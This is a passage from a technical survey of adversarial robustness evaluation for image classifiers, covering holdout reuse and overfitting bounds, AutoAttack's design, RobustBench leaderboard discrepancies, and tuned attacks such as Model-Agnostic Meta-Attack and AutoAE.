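The bound assumed that the designer wrote down the candidates in advance. In practice, people look at a result, change the attack and try again. A held-out pool can reveal overfitting from this process only while nobody acts on its results. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a team in a machine-learning competition changes its model because of a score on the held-out data, the model depends on that data, and later scores may rise even if the model hasn't improved.

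Some of this happens even without feedback. Suppose 20 versions of an attack have the same average score over all models, and each version's score on any one model varies randomly around that average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. If each version is tested on four held-out models, its average score has a standard deviation of half a point, and the version that looks strongest will seem about 0.93 points stronger than it is. With 50 held-out models, the exaggeration would be about 0.26 points.

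The union bound covers that case because the 20 versions existed beforehand. When each version depends on earlier scores, the bound has to cover many more candidates. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count these candidates for a test with $n$ items, each of which a candidate either passes or fails. Each score has $n+1$ possible values, so by round $k$ the designer may have arrived at any of $(n+1)^{k-1}$ candidates. The logarithm of the number of candidates therefore grows in proportion to $k$, rather than with $\ln k$ as it does when the versions are fixed beforehand.

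Suppose a designer has 50 held-out models and learns only how many of them each attack breaks. The bound on the error is 0.24 for ten attacks fixed in advance and 0.63 for ten attacks that each depend on the earlier results. With 10,000 items instead of 50 models, the bounds are 0.017 and 0.066.

Blum and Hardt show that a competitor can score well on held-out labels without learning anything about the task. Their hypothetical competitor submits random answers to a two-class problem, keeps the submissions that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000.

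Their remedy, called the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the competitor gets no information from small chance gains. The worst-case error after $k$ submissions is of order $(\ln k/n)^{1/3}$. If the unknown constant factor were 1, the error after a hundred submissions would be 0.08 for $n = 10{,}000$ images and 0.45 for $n = 50$ models.

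Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a different safeguard, Thresholdout. It works like this:

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout computes that average on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two are close, within a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training average and reveals almost nothing about the held-out data.
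4. If they are further apart, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With enough data, the analyst can ask a huge number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But with its published constants, the theorem requires about a million held-out items for ten questions, a budget of one, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence. The constants are conservative and the method may work with far fewer items, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of models.

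Attack designers also usually see a separate result for each model, so they can work on the ones that resisted the attack. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks that score several criteria at once. Over a range of test-set sizes, the amount of extra data needed for safe reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The theorem isn't about attacks, but it suggests that publishing a score for every held-out model would make the pool unsafe to reuse sooner than publishing one average.

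### Published defenses are not a random sample

All these guarantees assume that the development models and future models come from the same population, and robustness research violates this assumption more clearly than any other.

Entry rules and missing code determine which published defenses reach a pool, but the standard attacks also affect which defenses are published. Researchers usually test a new defense against these attacks before publishing, and a defense with a low score is less likely to appear in a paper. Published defenses will therefore include a disproportionate number on which the standard attacks happen to work badly, even if no one intends it.

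Suppose an attack measures robust accuracy correctly on adversarially trained models but overstates it by 20 points on every other kind of defense. If the other kinds make up 5% of existing defenses, the average error is one point. If they make up 40% of next year's defenses, the average error rises to eight points, even though the error on each kind is unchanged. A random sample of 10,000 existing models would estimate the one-point error very precisely but would not show that it could rise to eight.

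Balcan and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption, that training problems and future problems come from one unknown but fixed distribution. This is reasonable for a company that schedules similar deliveries every day, but much less reasonable when the next problem comes from someone who has studied the current solution.

Four defenses chosen to be different from one another may reveal more than 50 drawn at random from a population dominated by adversarial training. But the bound doesn't apply to a pool chosen this way, so the designer has to argue that the pool covers the relevant kinds of defense.

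### Why reused test images did less harm than feared

The theory of adaptive reuse suggests that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet should have stopped giving reliable estimates of accuracy on new images long ago, since researchers have tuned classifiers on the same test images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested existing classifiers on the new images.

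Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The newest and most heavily tuned classifiers lost the least, although they should have lost the most if overfitting to the old images had caused the drop. One CIFAR-10 network went from 93.5% to 85.2% and a better one from 95.9% to 89.7%, so the better network's lead grew from 2.4 points to 4.5. The order of the classifiers hardly changed on either dataset.

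Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to a difference between the old and new images. On ImageNet, they could shift average accuracy by about 14 percentage points by changing how they selected correctly labelled photographs from the same source. They concede that they would not have detected overfitting that lowered every classifier's accuracy by the same amount. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) still accepts the difference between the image sets as the main explanation.

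*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided that complication by using 120 competitions on Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data while a competition runs, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. The two parts are usually random subsets of the same data. In the competitions scored by accuracy, the public and hidden scores mostly agreed closely, even with up to 35,000 submissions.

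Further tuning on validation data can lead to a worse choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large body of tuning results and found that this happened more often than people had assumed. The loss was typically mild but occasionally severe.

Several factors could plausibly explain why reuse did so little damage. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements behave a bit like the Ladder. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* limits that explanation to cases where the feedback is simple.

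Similarity among the candidates may matter too. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. If one classifier's test score is accurate, a near-copy's score is unlikely to be far off. By accounting for this similarity, they could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many classifiers as the plain union bound allows.

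Another explanation is based on how much information the tuning can use. Dwork and colleagues note that if all the results an analyst has seen fit into $b$ bits, they can have led to at most $2^b$ choices. A choice among 1,000 attacks takes about ten bits. A choice that takes 100 bits would raise the bound to 0.06 for 10,000 images, but to 0.85 for 50 models. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews a related proposal from 2021 to judge overfitting by how briefly one could describe a model to an expert who hasn't seen the test results.

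### What carries over from images to models

Some of this reassurance applies to attacks. Variants of PGD are often very similar, so the similarity argument holds for them, and an attack with three or four settings can't encode much information about its development pool.

Roelofs and colleagues' guidance on sample size doesn't carry over to robustness benchmarks tuned on a few models. They suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and most of their exceptions had far fewer. One competition with a large gap had a public test set of 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. A robustness benchmark with 10,000 images and four development models is similar, because its many measurements come from only four models.

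When the candidate attacks are similar, choosing a bad one does less harm. Similarity among the models in the pool is a problem, though, because it reduces the effective sample size, so the designer learns less from each model. Mania and colleagues' result concerns similar candidates, so it is no reason to worry less about a pool of related defenses.

Recht and colleagues tested existing classifiers on new images. One of these classifiers was the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy followed the same trend as the others. But Recht and colleagues measured accuracy without an attack, so their result doesn't show whether an attack tuned on that network would work on a different defense.

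Their larger finding was that even a careful attempt to collect the same kind of photographs for ImageNet produced a set on which accuracy was more than ten points lower. This is less reassuring for attack designers, because people who build new defenses are trying to defeat the attack, whereas nobody chose those photographs to defeat the classifiers.

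## One fixed attack run on many published defenses

Researchers who publish a defense usually choose the attack that tests it and set the attack's step size, loss and number of rounds themselves. This makes scores from different papers hard to compare, and a poor choice can hide a weakness in the defense. Croce and Hein fixed AutoAttack's settings once, so that users have none to choose, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. RobustBench has since run it on many more. *Less is more* describes it as the most used framework for this kind of test.

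AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD, an improved form of PGD, with two losses, and combines it with FAB and Square Attack, which work on other principles.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit, which is 16 levels when the limit is 8. Such a long step can cross the whole allowed range, so the early rounds explore widely. Each round also carries over part of the previous move:

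$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+0.75\,(z^{t+1}-x^{t})+0.25\,(x^{t}-x^{t-1})\big)$$

Here $z^{t+1}$ is the picture that an ordinary PGD step would produce.

At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step. AutoAttack uses 100 rounds, which puts the checkpoints at rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step is halved if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
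- The step stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD continues from the image with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to start them from that image.

Suppose 15 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. The attack needed 17 to keep its step size, so it cuts the step size from 16 levels to 8 and returns to the best image it has found. If 15 of the next 19 steps raise the loss, the step size stays at 8 because more than 75% of the steps succeeded.

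Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of standard PGD on 43 models, giving every attack the same number of iterations and restarts. Even against the version that did best on each model, Auto-PGD was stronger on 32 models with cross-entropy loss, 37 with the plain margin between logits and 35 with Croce and Hein's own loss. It lost mainly on defenses that mask their gradients, where PGD with the longest step did best because it behaves more like a random search.

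### The difference-of-logits ratio

Cross-entropy can fail when a network's logits are very large. Croce and Hein therefore designed a second loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). Let $z_j$ be the logit of class $j$, let $y$ be the correct label, and let $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge z_{(3)}\ge\dots$ be the logits in descending order. The two losses are

$$\mathrm{CE}=-z_y+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

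The numerator of the DLR loss is the margin between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss stays the same.

If a three-class classifier outputs logits of 6 for the correct class and 4 and 1 for the others, its DLR loss is $-(6-4)/(6-1)=-0.4$. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged, but it raises the probability of the correct class from 0.88 to 1 within machine precision, and the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes.

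AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss, which tries to make the classifier output one particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. If the correct class ranks first, the numerator would then equal the old denominator, and the loss would stay at $-1$.

The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class.

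### FAB and Square Attack

FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the limit. AutoAttack's version also tries nine target classes, and in each round it uses a linear approximation of the boundary between the correct class and one of them. FAB needs gradients too, but it uses the gradients of the logits, and Croce and Hein report that it can work on models with masked gradients.

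Square Attack uses no gradients, only the classifier's class scores. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An image that withstands every attack in AutoAttack goes through 1,900 gradient-based steps (100 with cross-entropy loss, 900 with the targeted DLR loss and 900 of FAB), followed by 5,000 Square Attack queries. One of the defense papers in the study had tested its model with 36,000 steps of PGD (180 restarts of 200 steps each), which gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84%.

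### Which models shaped the settings

Croce and Hein give the values of Auto-PGD's constants, such as the 75% threshold, but don't say which models they used to choose them. They compared step sizes in detail on the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES networks, with one of each for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. All four networks are also in the re-evaluation. For FAB and Square Attack, they kept the settings of existing code.

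Croce and Hein do document one choice, between the targeted and untargeted versions of the DLR attack and of FAB, which they compared on 45 models. Outside MNIST, the targeted DLR attack gave a lower score on 35 of 36 models, by as much as 12.48 points, and targeted FAB did so on 29 of 32. The untargeted versions were mostly better on MNIST, but Square Attack beat both there, so they used the targeted versions throughout.

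All 45 of those models are among the 49 deterministic models in the re-evaluation. They influenced the attack, so they belong to the development pool, and the re-evaluation isn't a held-out test.

The low scores are still valid, but they can't show how well AutoAttack works on models it wasn't designed with.

Croce and Hein collected models from recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They used the original network if it was public or its authors sent it, and otherwise retrained it with the authors' code. Several authors didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code, so their defenses are missing from this pool too.

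### The re-evaluation

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one of the 49 deterministic models. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. These counts match Croce and Hein's tables, although their introduction mentions two exceptions. The only exception in the tables is a model with 52.84% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against a published 52.81%.

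Twelve of the 13 large drops were on CIFAR-10 and the other was on MNIST. Among the remaining 36 models, the largest drop was 9.15 points. Some of the original papers reported results on only part of the test set, so a small difference may partly reflect different images.

The common test also changed the order of the defenses. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Four of the five with the highest published scores, which ranged from 58.6% to 68.7%, fell below 37%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%. Seven of the other 24 models had published scores above 47.04% but scored below 44.04% on the common test, so comparing the published numbers would have wrongly suggested that they improved on the older method.

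The four attacks differ most on unusual defenses, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

| Defense | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
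| Replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Jacobian regularization | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks differ by less than half a point, so testing them only there would give little reason to prefer one to another. On the model trained with a replacement loss, the attack using cross-entropy leaves 89.48% of the images correctly classified, while the attack using the DLR loss leaves none.

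K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes. This makes gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples, and Square Attack found many errors that the other attacks missed.

The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four. It was at most 12 points worse than the best single attack on all 49 models. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

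Using four attacks protects against the failure of any one of them only if another works on the same model. Three of the four need useful gradients, so if a defense makes gradients uninformative, the evaluation depends on Square Attack alone, which is limited to 5,000 queries.

Some researchers still test new defenses in other ways. Khan and colleagues tested their own with a single-step gradient attack, PGD and an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, so their scores aren't comparable with those on an AutoAttack leaderboard.

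### Two scores and a warning flag

The standard score that RobustBench publishes for each model is its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Croce and colleagues run the attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other attack. Anyone can submit a lower result, and Croce and colleagues particularly encourage adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defense. In late 2020, RobustBench's leaderboard had only one robustness column, which showed a paper's reported score if it was lower than AutoAttack's. With both columns, readers can compare models under the same attack and see where another attack has produced a lower accuracy.

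The best-known column omits a lower result that RobustBench once displayed. The 2020 page gave 52.81% for the one model on which AutoAttack had not beaten the published result, but the current page gives 52.84% in both columns.

Croce and colleagues introduced a flag for potentially unreliable evaluations because of k-winners-take-all. On that defense, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished, which is a known warning sign of masked gradients. When they ran Square Attack again with 30 random restarts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The software now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

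### How often the two scores differ

In April 2026, the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 listed 98 defended models and one undefended network. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, listed 38. The standard score exceeded the best known score by these amounts:

| Difference | CIFAR-10 models | CIFAR-100 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 34 |
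| 0.01 to 0.13 points | 11 | 3 |
| 0.37 points | 1 | 0 |
| 2.18 to 11.10 points | 4 | 1 |

The average difference over the 98 CIFAR-10 models is 0.25 points, but four models account for 96% of the total.

A difference of zero can mean that stronger attacks failed to lower the score, or that nobody tried one and reported the result. The 11 small CIFAR-10 differences help to separate these explanations. They all come from three papers that report results for AutoAttack plus another attack, MultiTargeted. On the 12 entries from these papers, all ordinary adversarially trained networks, the further attack lowered the score in 11 cases, but never by more than 13 images out of 10,000. Many of the zeros would probably turn into equally small differences if someone ran the same attack on those models.

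The large differences occur on less ordinary models. One is k-winners-take-all. The others are networks to which researchers added a component. MeanSparse adds an operator after training. Another defense adds a neural ODE block, a component that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The leaderboards name the network underneath each one, so the scores with and without the component can be compared:

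| Added component | Network without it, AutoAttack | Network with it, AutoAttack | Network with it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

According to the standard score, the added component makes the network more robust in all four cases, by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but each modified network is less robust than the original when the best known score is used. These figures remove the evidence that the components help. They don't prove that the components do harm, because the original networks may not have faced equally determined attackers.

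The attacks that produced these lower scores needed only modest changes. For MeanSparse, the attacker ran Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient for the added operator, much like the workaround for input rounding. For the neural ODE block, the attacker only had to compute adversarial examples on the original network and transfer them to the modified one.

If the ranking used the standard score without these corrections, MeanSparse would be first on CIFAR-10 instead of second, and the neural ODE model would be fifth instead of sixteenth.

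The flag marks only some of these cases. It appears to be set for two CIFAR-10 models, the neural ODE model and k-winners-take-all, which have the two largest differences. It is not set for the two MeanSparse models, although AutoAttack overstated their robustness by at least 2.18 and 3.14 points. The flag depends on Square Attack finding errors that the gradient-based attacks miss, so it is not set when all four attacks miss the same errors. The leaderboard lists the flag as unknown for 31 of the 98 models, mostly older ones.

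The leaderboard also comes closer to a held-out test than the original re-evaluation did. Of its 98 defended models, 73 were not in Croce and Hein's 2020 tables, and most of those are newer than the attack. The other 25 have exactly the same AutoAttack scores in both places.

Of those 73 , there are 58 with no lower result on record, 11 that differ by at most 0.13 points, and four that differ by between 0.37 and 7.08 points. Three of these four are the networks with added components, and the fourth, MixedNUTS, combines two classifiers. AutoAttack's settings therefore seem to still work well on newer adversarially trained networks. There are few cases of other designs, but they include most of the known failures.

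### Newer attacks and shortened versions

Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if another standardized attack without adjustable settings consistently beat it on a wide set of models using a similar amount of computation. Six years after AutoAttack was published, the standard score still comes from it.

A new attack can improve only slightly on existing ones when tested on the usual models. In 2021, Croce and colleagues noted that the two best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues differed by only 0.03 points, and the second and third by 0.04.

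Gains on newer adversarially trained models can be just as small. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard lists two best known scores from MALT, an attack that Melamed and colleagues published in 2024. MALT lowered robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66% on the first-placed model and from 38.83% to 38.77% on the fifth-placed model, a difference of one and six images out of 10,000, respectively.

Both models are adversarially trained WideResNets from the same paper. The results show that AutoAttack missed a few errors on them, but not whether MALT would do better on a different kind of defense, where it may have several points of room to improve. An attack could also be worth using for its speed, which a robustness score doesn't measure.

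Shortening the attack can raise scores. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) tested a new defense with a procedure that lists Auto-PGD and Square Attack but not FAB, and retested the original networks under the same attack settings. The first-placed CIFAR-10 model scored 74.1%, against 73.71% on the leaderboard, and the fifth-placed model scored 71.3%, against 70.69%. The ninth-placed model scored the same in both. For the fifth- and ninth-placed models, accuracy on unaltered images differs slightly from the leaderboard, so Wang may have used slightly different versions.

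An extra 0.4 points is small next to the 30-point drops of 2020. But the top two CIFAR-10 models are now only 0.61 points apart in best known accuracy, so a score from a slightly weaker attack can give a new defense the wrong rank. Wang avoids part of this problem by comparing each modified network with its original under the same procedure, not with the leaderboard.

### Defenses that a fixed attack does not fit

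Croce and Hein also tested randomized defenses, which RobustBench excludes. They found lower robust accuracy than published in all nine comparisons, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The nine comparisons involved only six models, because they tested three of them at two perturbation limits. The six published figures for those three models are also less exact, because Croce and Hein had to extrapolate them.

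For the other three models, Croce and Hein had to change AutoAttack. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients of the same picture at every step. It used the untargeted losses, and cross-entropy did best, since it keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label. They left out FAB because it stops at or very near the boundary, where a picture may be classified correctly on the next run. Where they used Square Attack, they cut it to 1,000 rounds because each round now took 20 runs of the model.

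The models that appear twice needed no averaging because their random component has little influence. Croce and Hein attacked one of them without its random component and reused the same adversarial examples on the other two. The evidence for averaging therefore comes from only three models, and the leaderboard has no later randomized defenses to test it on.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three of RobustBench's rules. The MeanSparse entries are examples.

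Wang's defense may be another that meets the rules but misleads a gradient-based attack. It replaces the last layer of a trained network with one that compares the image's features with a reference point for each class. Those reference points depend partly on which class the original last layer picks for each image in the batch, so they jump when one of those picks changes. The defense appears to meet the rules because it has non-zero gradients, uses no randomness and runs no optimization loop while classifying. But Wang warns that its gradients poorly match what the network computes, and that an ordinary gradient-based test would give a false sense of security.

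Wang therefore attacked two substitute models, the original network and a smoothed version of the new one, and tested the resulting images on the defense. Under this attack, the new layer raised the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks by 1.6 to 5.6 points. Added components on the leaderboard once showed similar gains under AutoAttack, but those gains disappeared when someone adapted the attack. Because Wang did adapt the attack, the evidence is stronger than a standard score. But Wang designed both the defense and the attack, and attacks on the two substitutes may miss a weakness that an outsider would find.

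## Experiments that tune an attack on some models and test it on others

Croce and Hein reported AutoAttack's constants but didn't say which models they had used to choose most of them. In several other studies, a program tunes the attack on a fixed list of models, so the development pool is known and researchers can test the finished attack on models outside it.

Such a test is easier to judge with two other scores for each held-out model, one from a standard attack and one from the same method tuned on the held-out model itself. Suppose a model is 50.0% accurate under a standard attack, 49.7% under an attack tuned on other models, and 49.6% under an attack tuned on the model itself. Compared with the standard attack, tuning on the model itself lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, and tuning on other models achieves 0.3 points of that reduction.

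### A learned update rule

Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At step $t$, the network $m_\phi$ receives the gradient $\nabla_t$ and its memory $h_t$, and returns a direction $g_t$ and a new memory:

$$[g_t,h_{t+1}]=m_\phi(\nabla_t,h_t),\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,g_t\big)$$

PGD always takes full steps, but the network can also take smaller ones because its output can be anything between −1 and 1. The network processes each colour value separately with the same set of only about 5,000 weights, which leaves little room to memorize pictures.

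Yang and colleagues train the network to keep the loss high at every step, and they penalize it for straying from PGD's direction. For a set of models $F$, they maximize

$$J(\phi;F)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(L(f(x^{t}),y)-\lambda\,\lVert g_t-\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_t)\rVert^2\Big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over the models in $F$ and the training images, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The penalty made training faster and the finished attack stronger.

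To limit overfitting to the four training models, the program splits them at random in each round into three to learn from, $A$, and one to check on, $B$, and maximizes

$$J(\phi;A)+\mu\,J\big(\phi+\beta\nabla_\phi J(\phi;A);\,B\big)$$

A round has four steps:

1. Attack some images on the three models in $A$, and work out which change to the weights would raise $J$ there.
2. Make a small trial change in that direction.
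3. Attack the model in $B$ with the trial weights.
4. Go back to the original weights and change them so as to raise both terms, which count equally because $\mu$ is 1.

A change that helps on three models but hurts on the fourth is therefore worth less than one that helps on all four.

Yang and colleagues trained their attack on four CIFAR-10 defenses and tested it on four others. With the split and one choice of training models, the attack reduced the accuracy of the held-out model Pre-Training to 56.74%. Training on the same four models without the split reduced it to 56.81%, and picking the best of four optimizers, each trained on one model, reduced it to 56.84%. On the other three held-out models, the split let the attack fool between 4 and 9 more images in 10,000. Repeated runs without the split differed by only an image or two, so these gains are probably real.

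They look less impressive next to ordinary PGD, which Yang and colleagues ran in a separate experiment with the same step size and number of steps. That experiment also included optimizers trained on the tested model itself. Two models appear in both experiments:

| Attack (20 steps) | Pre-Training | FastAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.77% | 46.69% |
| Best of four single-model optimizers | 56.84% | 46.78% |
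| Trained on four other models, no split | 56.81% | 46.75% |
| Trained on four other models, with the split | 56.74% | 46.69% |
| Trained on the tested model itself | 56.63% | 46.54% |

If both experiments used the same loss, as the similar scores suggest, the optimizers trained on other models without the split did worse than plain PGD. With the split, they roughly matched PGD. Training on the tested model gained about 0.15 points, and training on other models achieved very little of that gain.

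Pre-Training may not be fully held out either. Yang and colleagues used it to compare five values of $\mu$ and three ways of dividing the four training models. The scores ranged from 56.74% to 56.80%, and the best settings are the ones in their main experiments. If these comparisons decided the settings, Pre-Training belongs to the development pool.

The comparison with AutoAttack used a much stronger version of the attack, with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Each restart began by pushing the logits in a random direction to vary the starting points more. This attack scored lower than AutoAttack on all 12 CIFAR-10 defenses, by 0.03 to 0.40 points, and needed 2,000 runs of the model per image, compared with up to 7,400 for AutoAttack.

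Four of the 12 defenses were the training models: TRADES, AWP (which perturbs the network's weights during training), Unlabeled (which uses extra unlabelled images) and HYDRA (which prunes the network). The average gain over AutoAttack was 0.06 points on these four and 0.12 on the other eight, so there is no sign of overfitting. Comparing the learned rule with PGD, with the same kind of starting points and the same numbers of steps and restarts, tests the rule more directly. Its average gain over PGD is about 0.12 points on both groups.

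Yang and colleagues also trained a separate optimizer for each of the 12 defenses. On each defense, the separate and shared optimizers' scores differed by no more than 0.03 points. Applying the rule to new models therefore made almost no difference here, although it had eliminated nearly the whole gain in the 20-step test. The extra steps and restarts probably make up for a rule that fits the model less well.

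All 12 defenses use adversarial training, and 11 of them are WideResNets. Yang and colleagues chose only adversarially trained models because these are more robust than other defenses. They also ran the attack, without retraining it, on three CIFAR-100 models and two ImageNet models, all adversarially trained. The attack scored 0.01 to 0.05 points lower than AutoAttack on four of these models and the same on the fifth.

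Their test of generalization to new images had a weaker design, because the training images came from the same CIFAR-10 test set they used for scoring. Training one optimizer on 1,000 images left 90% of the test set unused, but training another on 10,000 used all of it. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results are better evidence that the attack doesn't depend on particular images.

### Building an ensemble greedily

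*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, a program that automatically selects which existing attacks to combine and sets the number of steps for each.

It starts with an empty ensemble $E$. Let $Q(E)$ be the share of images that at least one attack in $E$ breaks. In every round, AutoAE adds the attack $a$ and step count $t$ with the most new successes per step:

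$$\frac{Q(E+(a,t))-Q(E)}{t}$$

AutoAE stops adding attacks when no candidate breaks anything new or when the next choice would exceed the limit on total steps. If the same attack is in the ensemble twice, AutoAE keeps only the longer run.

Suppose attack P breaks four of ten images in 10 steps, attack Q breaks six in 20 steps, and both break three of the same images. P breaks 0.4 images per step and Q breaks 0.3, so AutoAE picks P first. Q would then add three new images in 20 steps, or 0.15 per step. That is still an improvement, so AutoAE adds Q. The ensemble breaks seven images in 30 steps.

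An attack can never add more successes to a large ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it. Liu and colleagues used this property to prove that AutoAE reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the number of steps it uses. If the best ensemble could break half the images, AutoAE is guaranteed to break only about 32% of them. The guarantee also holds only for the model and images on which AutoAE builds the ensemble.

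The greedy choice can be bad on another model. Suppose a third attack, R, breaks three images that P also breaks. AutoAE will never add R, even if R is the only attack that works on some other defense.

This is a practical concern because all 11 candidate attacks, five for the per-pixel limit and six for the Euclidean limit, need gradients. Square Attack isn't on the list, although it was the strongest part of AutoAttack on k-winners-take-all. An AutoAE ensemble would probably do worse than AutoAttack on that defense.

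Liu and colleagues built one ensemble of attacks for the per-pixel limit and one for the Euclidean limit. For each, they used a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and they allowed at most 1,000 steps. They chose older models, ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards at the time, to test whether the ensembles would also work against stronger defenses. The final per-pixel ensemble contains four attacks, and the Euclidean one contains three.

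They then ran both ensembles unchanged on 45 models from RobustBench, including the top 15 for the Euclidean limit. The 14th-ranked of these comes from the same software library as the construction model and is almost certainly the same model, which would leave 44 held-out models. AutoAE and AutoAttack give identical scores for this model, 69.24%.

AutoAE set a new best-known score on 29 of the 45 models:

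| Leaderboard | Models tested | New best-known scores | Improvement over the old best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20 | 15 | Under 0.1 points for 14 models, 0.46 for one |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 15 | 4 | 0.01 to 0.04 points for three models, 3.28 for one |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 5 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.07 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 5 | 5 | 0.18 to 1.44 points |

The improvement is less than a tenth of a point in 22 of the 29 cases. The 3.28-point drop, from 67.68% to 64.40%, is an outlier that needs independent confirmation, because the same ensemble changed none of the other 14 Euclidean scores by more than 0.04 points.

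AutoAE lowered the scores of models from at least eight papers on the 8/255 list, but on RobustBench's April 2026 list, the small differences between standard and best-known scores come from only three papers. Most of AutoAE's lower scores are therefore missing from the leaderboard, and some models have equal standard and best-known scores only because nobody submitted a lower one.

MultiTargeted, which runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn, is in both AutoAE ensembles but not in AutoAttack. Adding it to AutoAttack by hand also lowers scores slightly, so part of AutoAE's gain may come from a better list of candidate attacks rather than from how it chooses among them.

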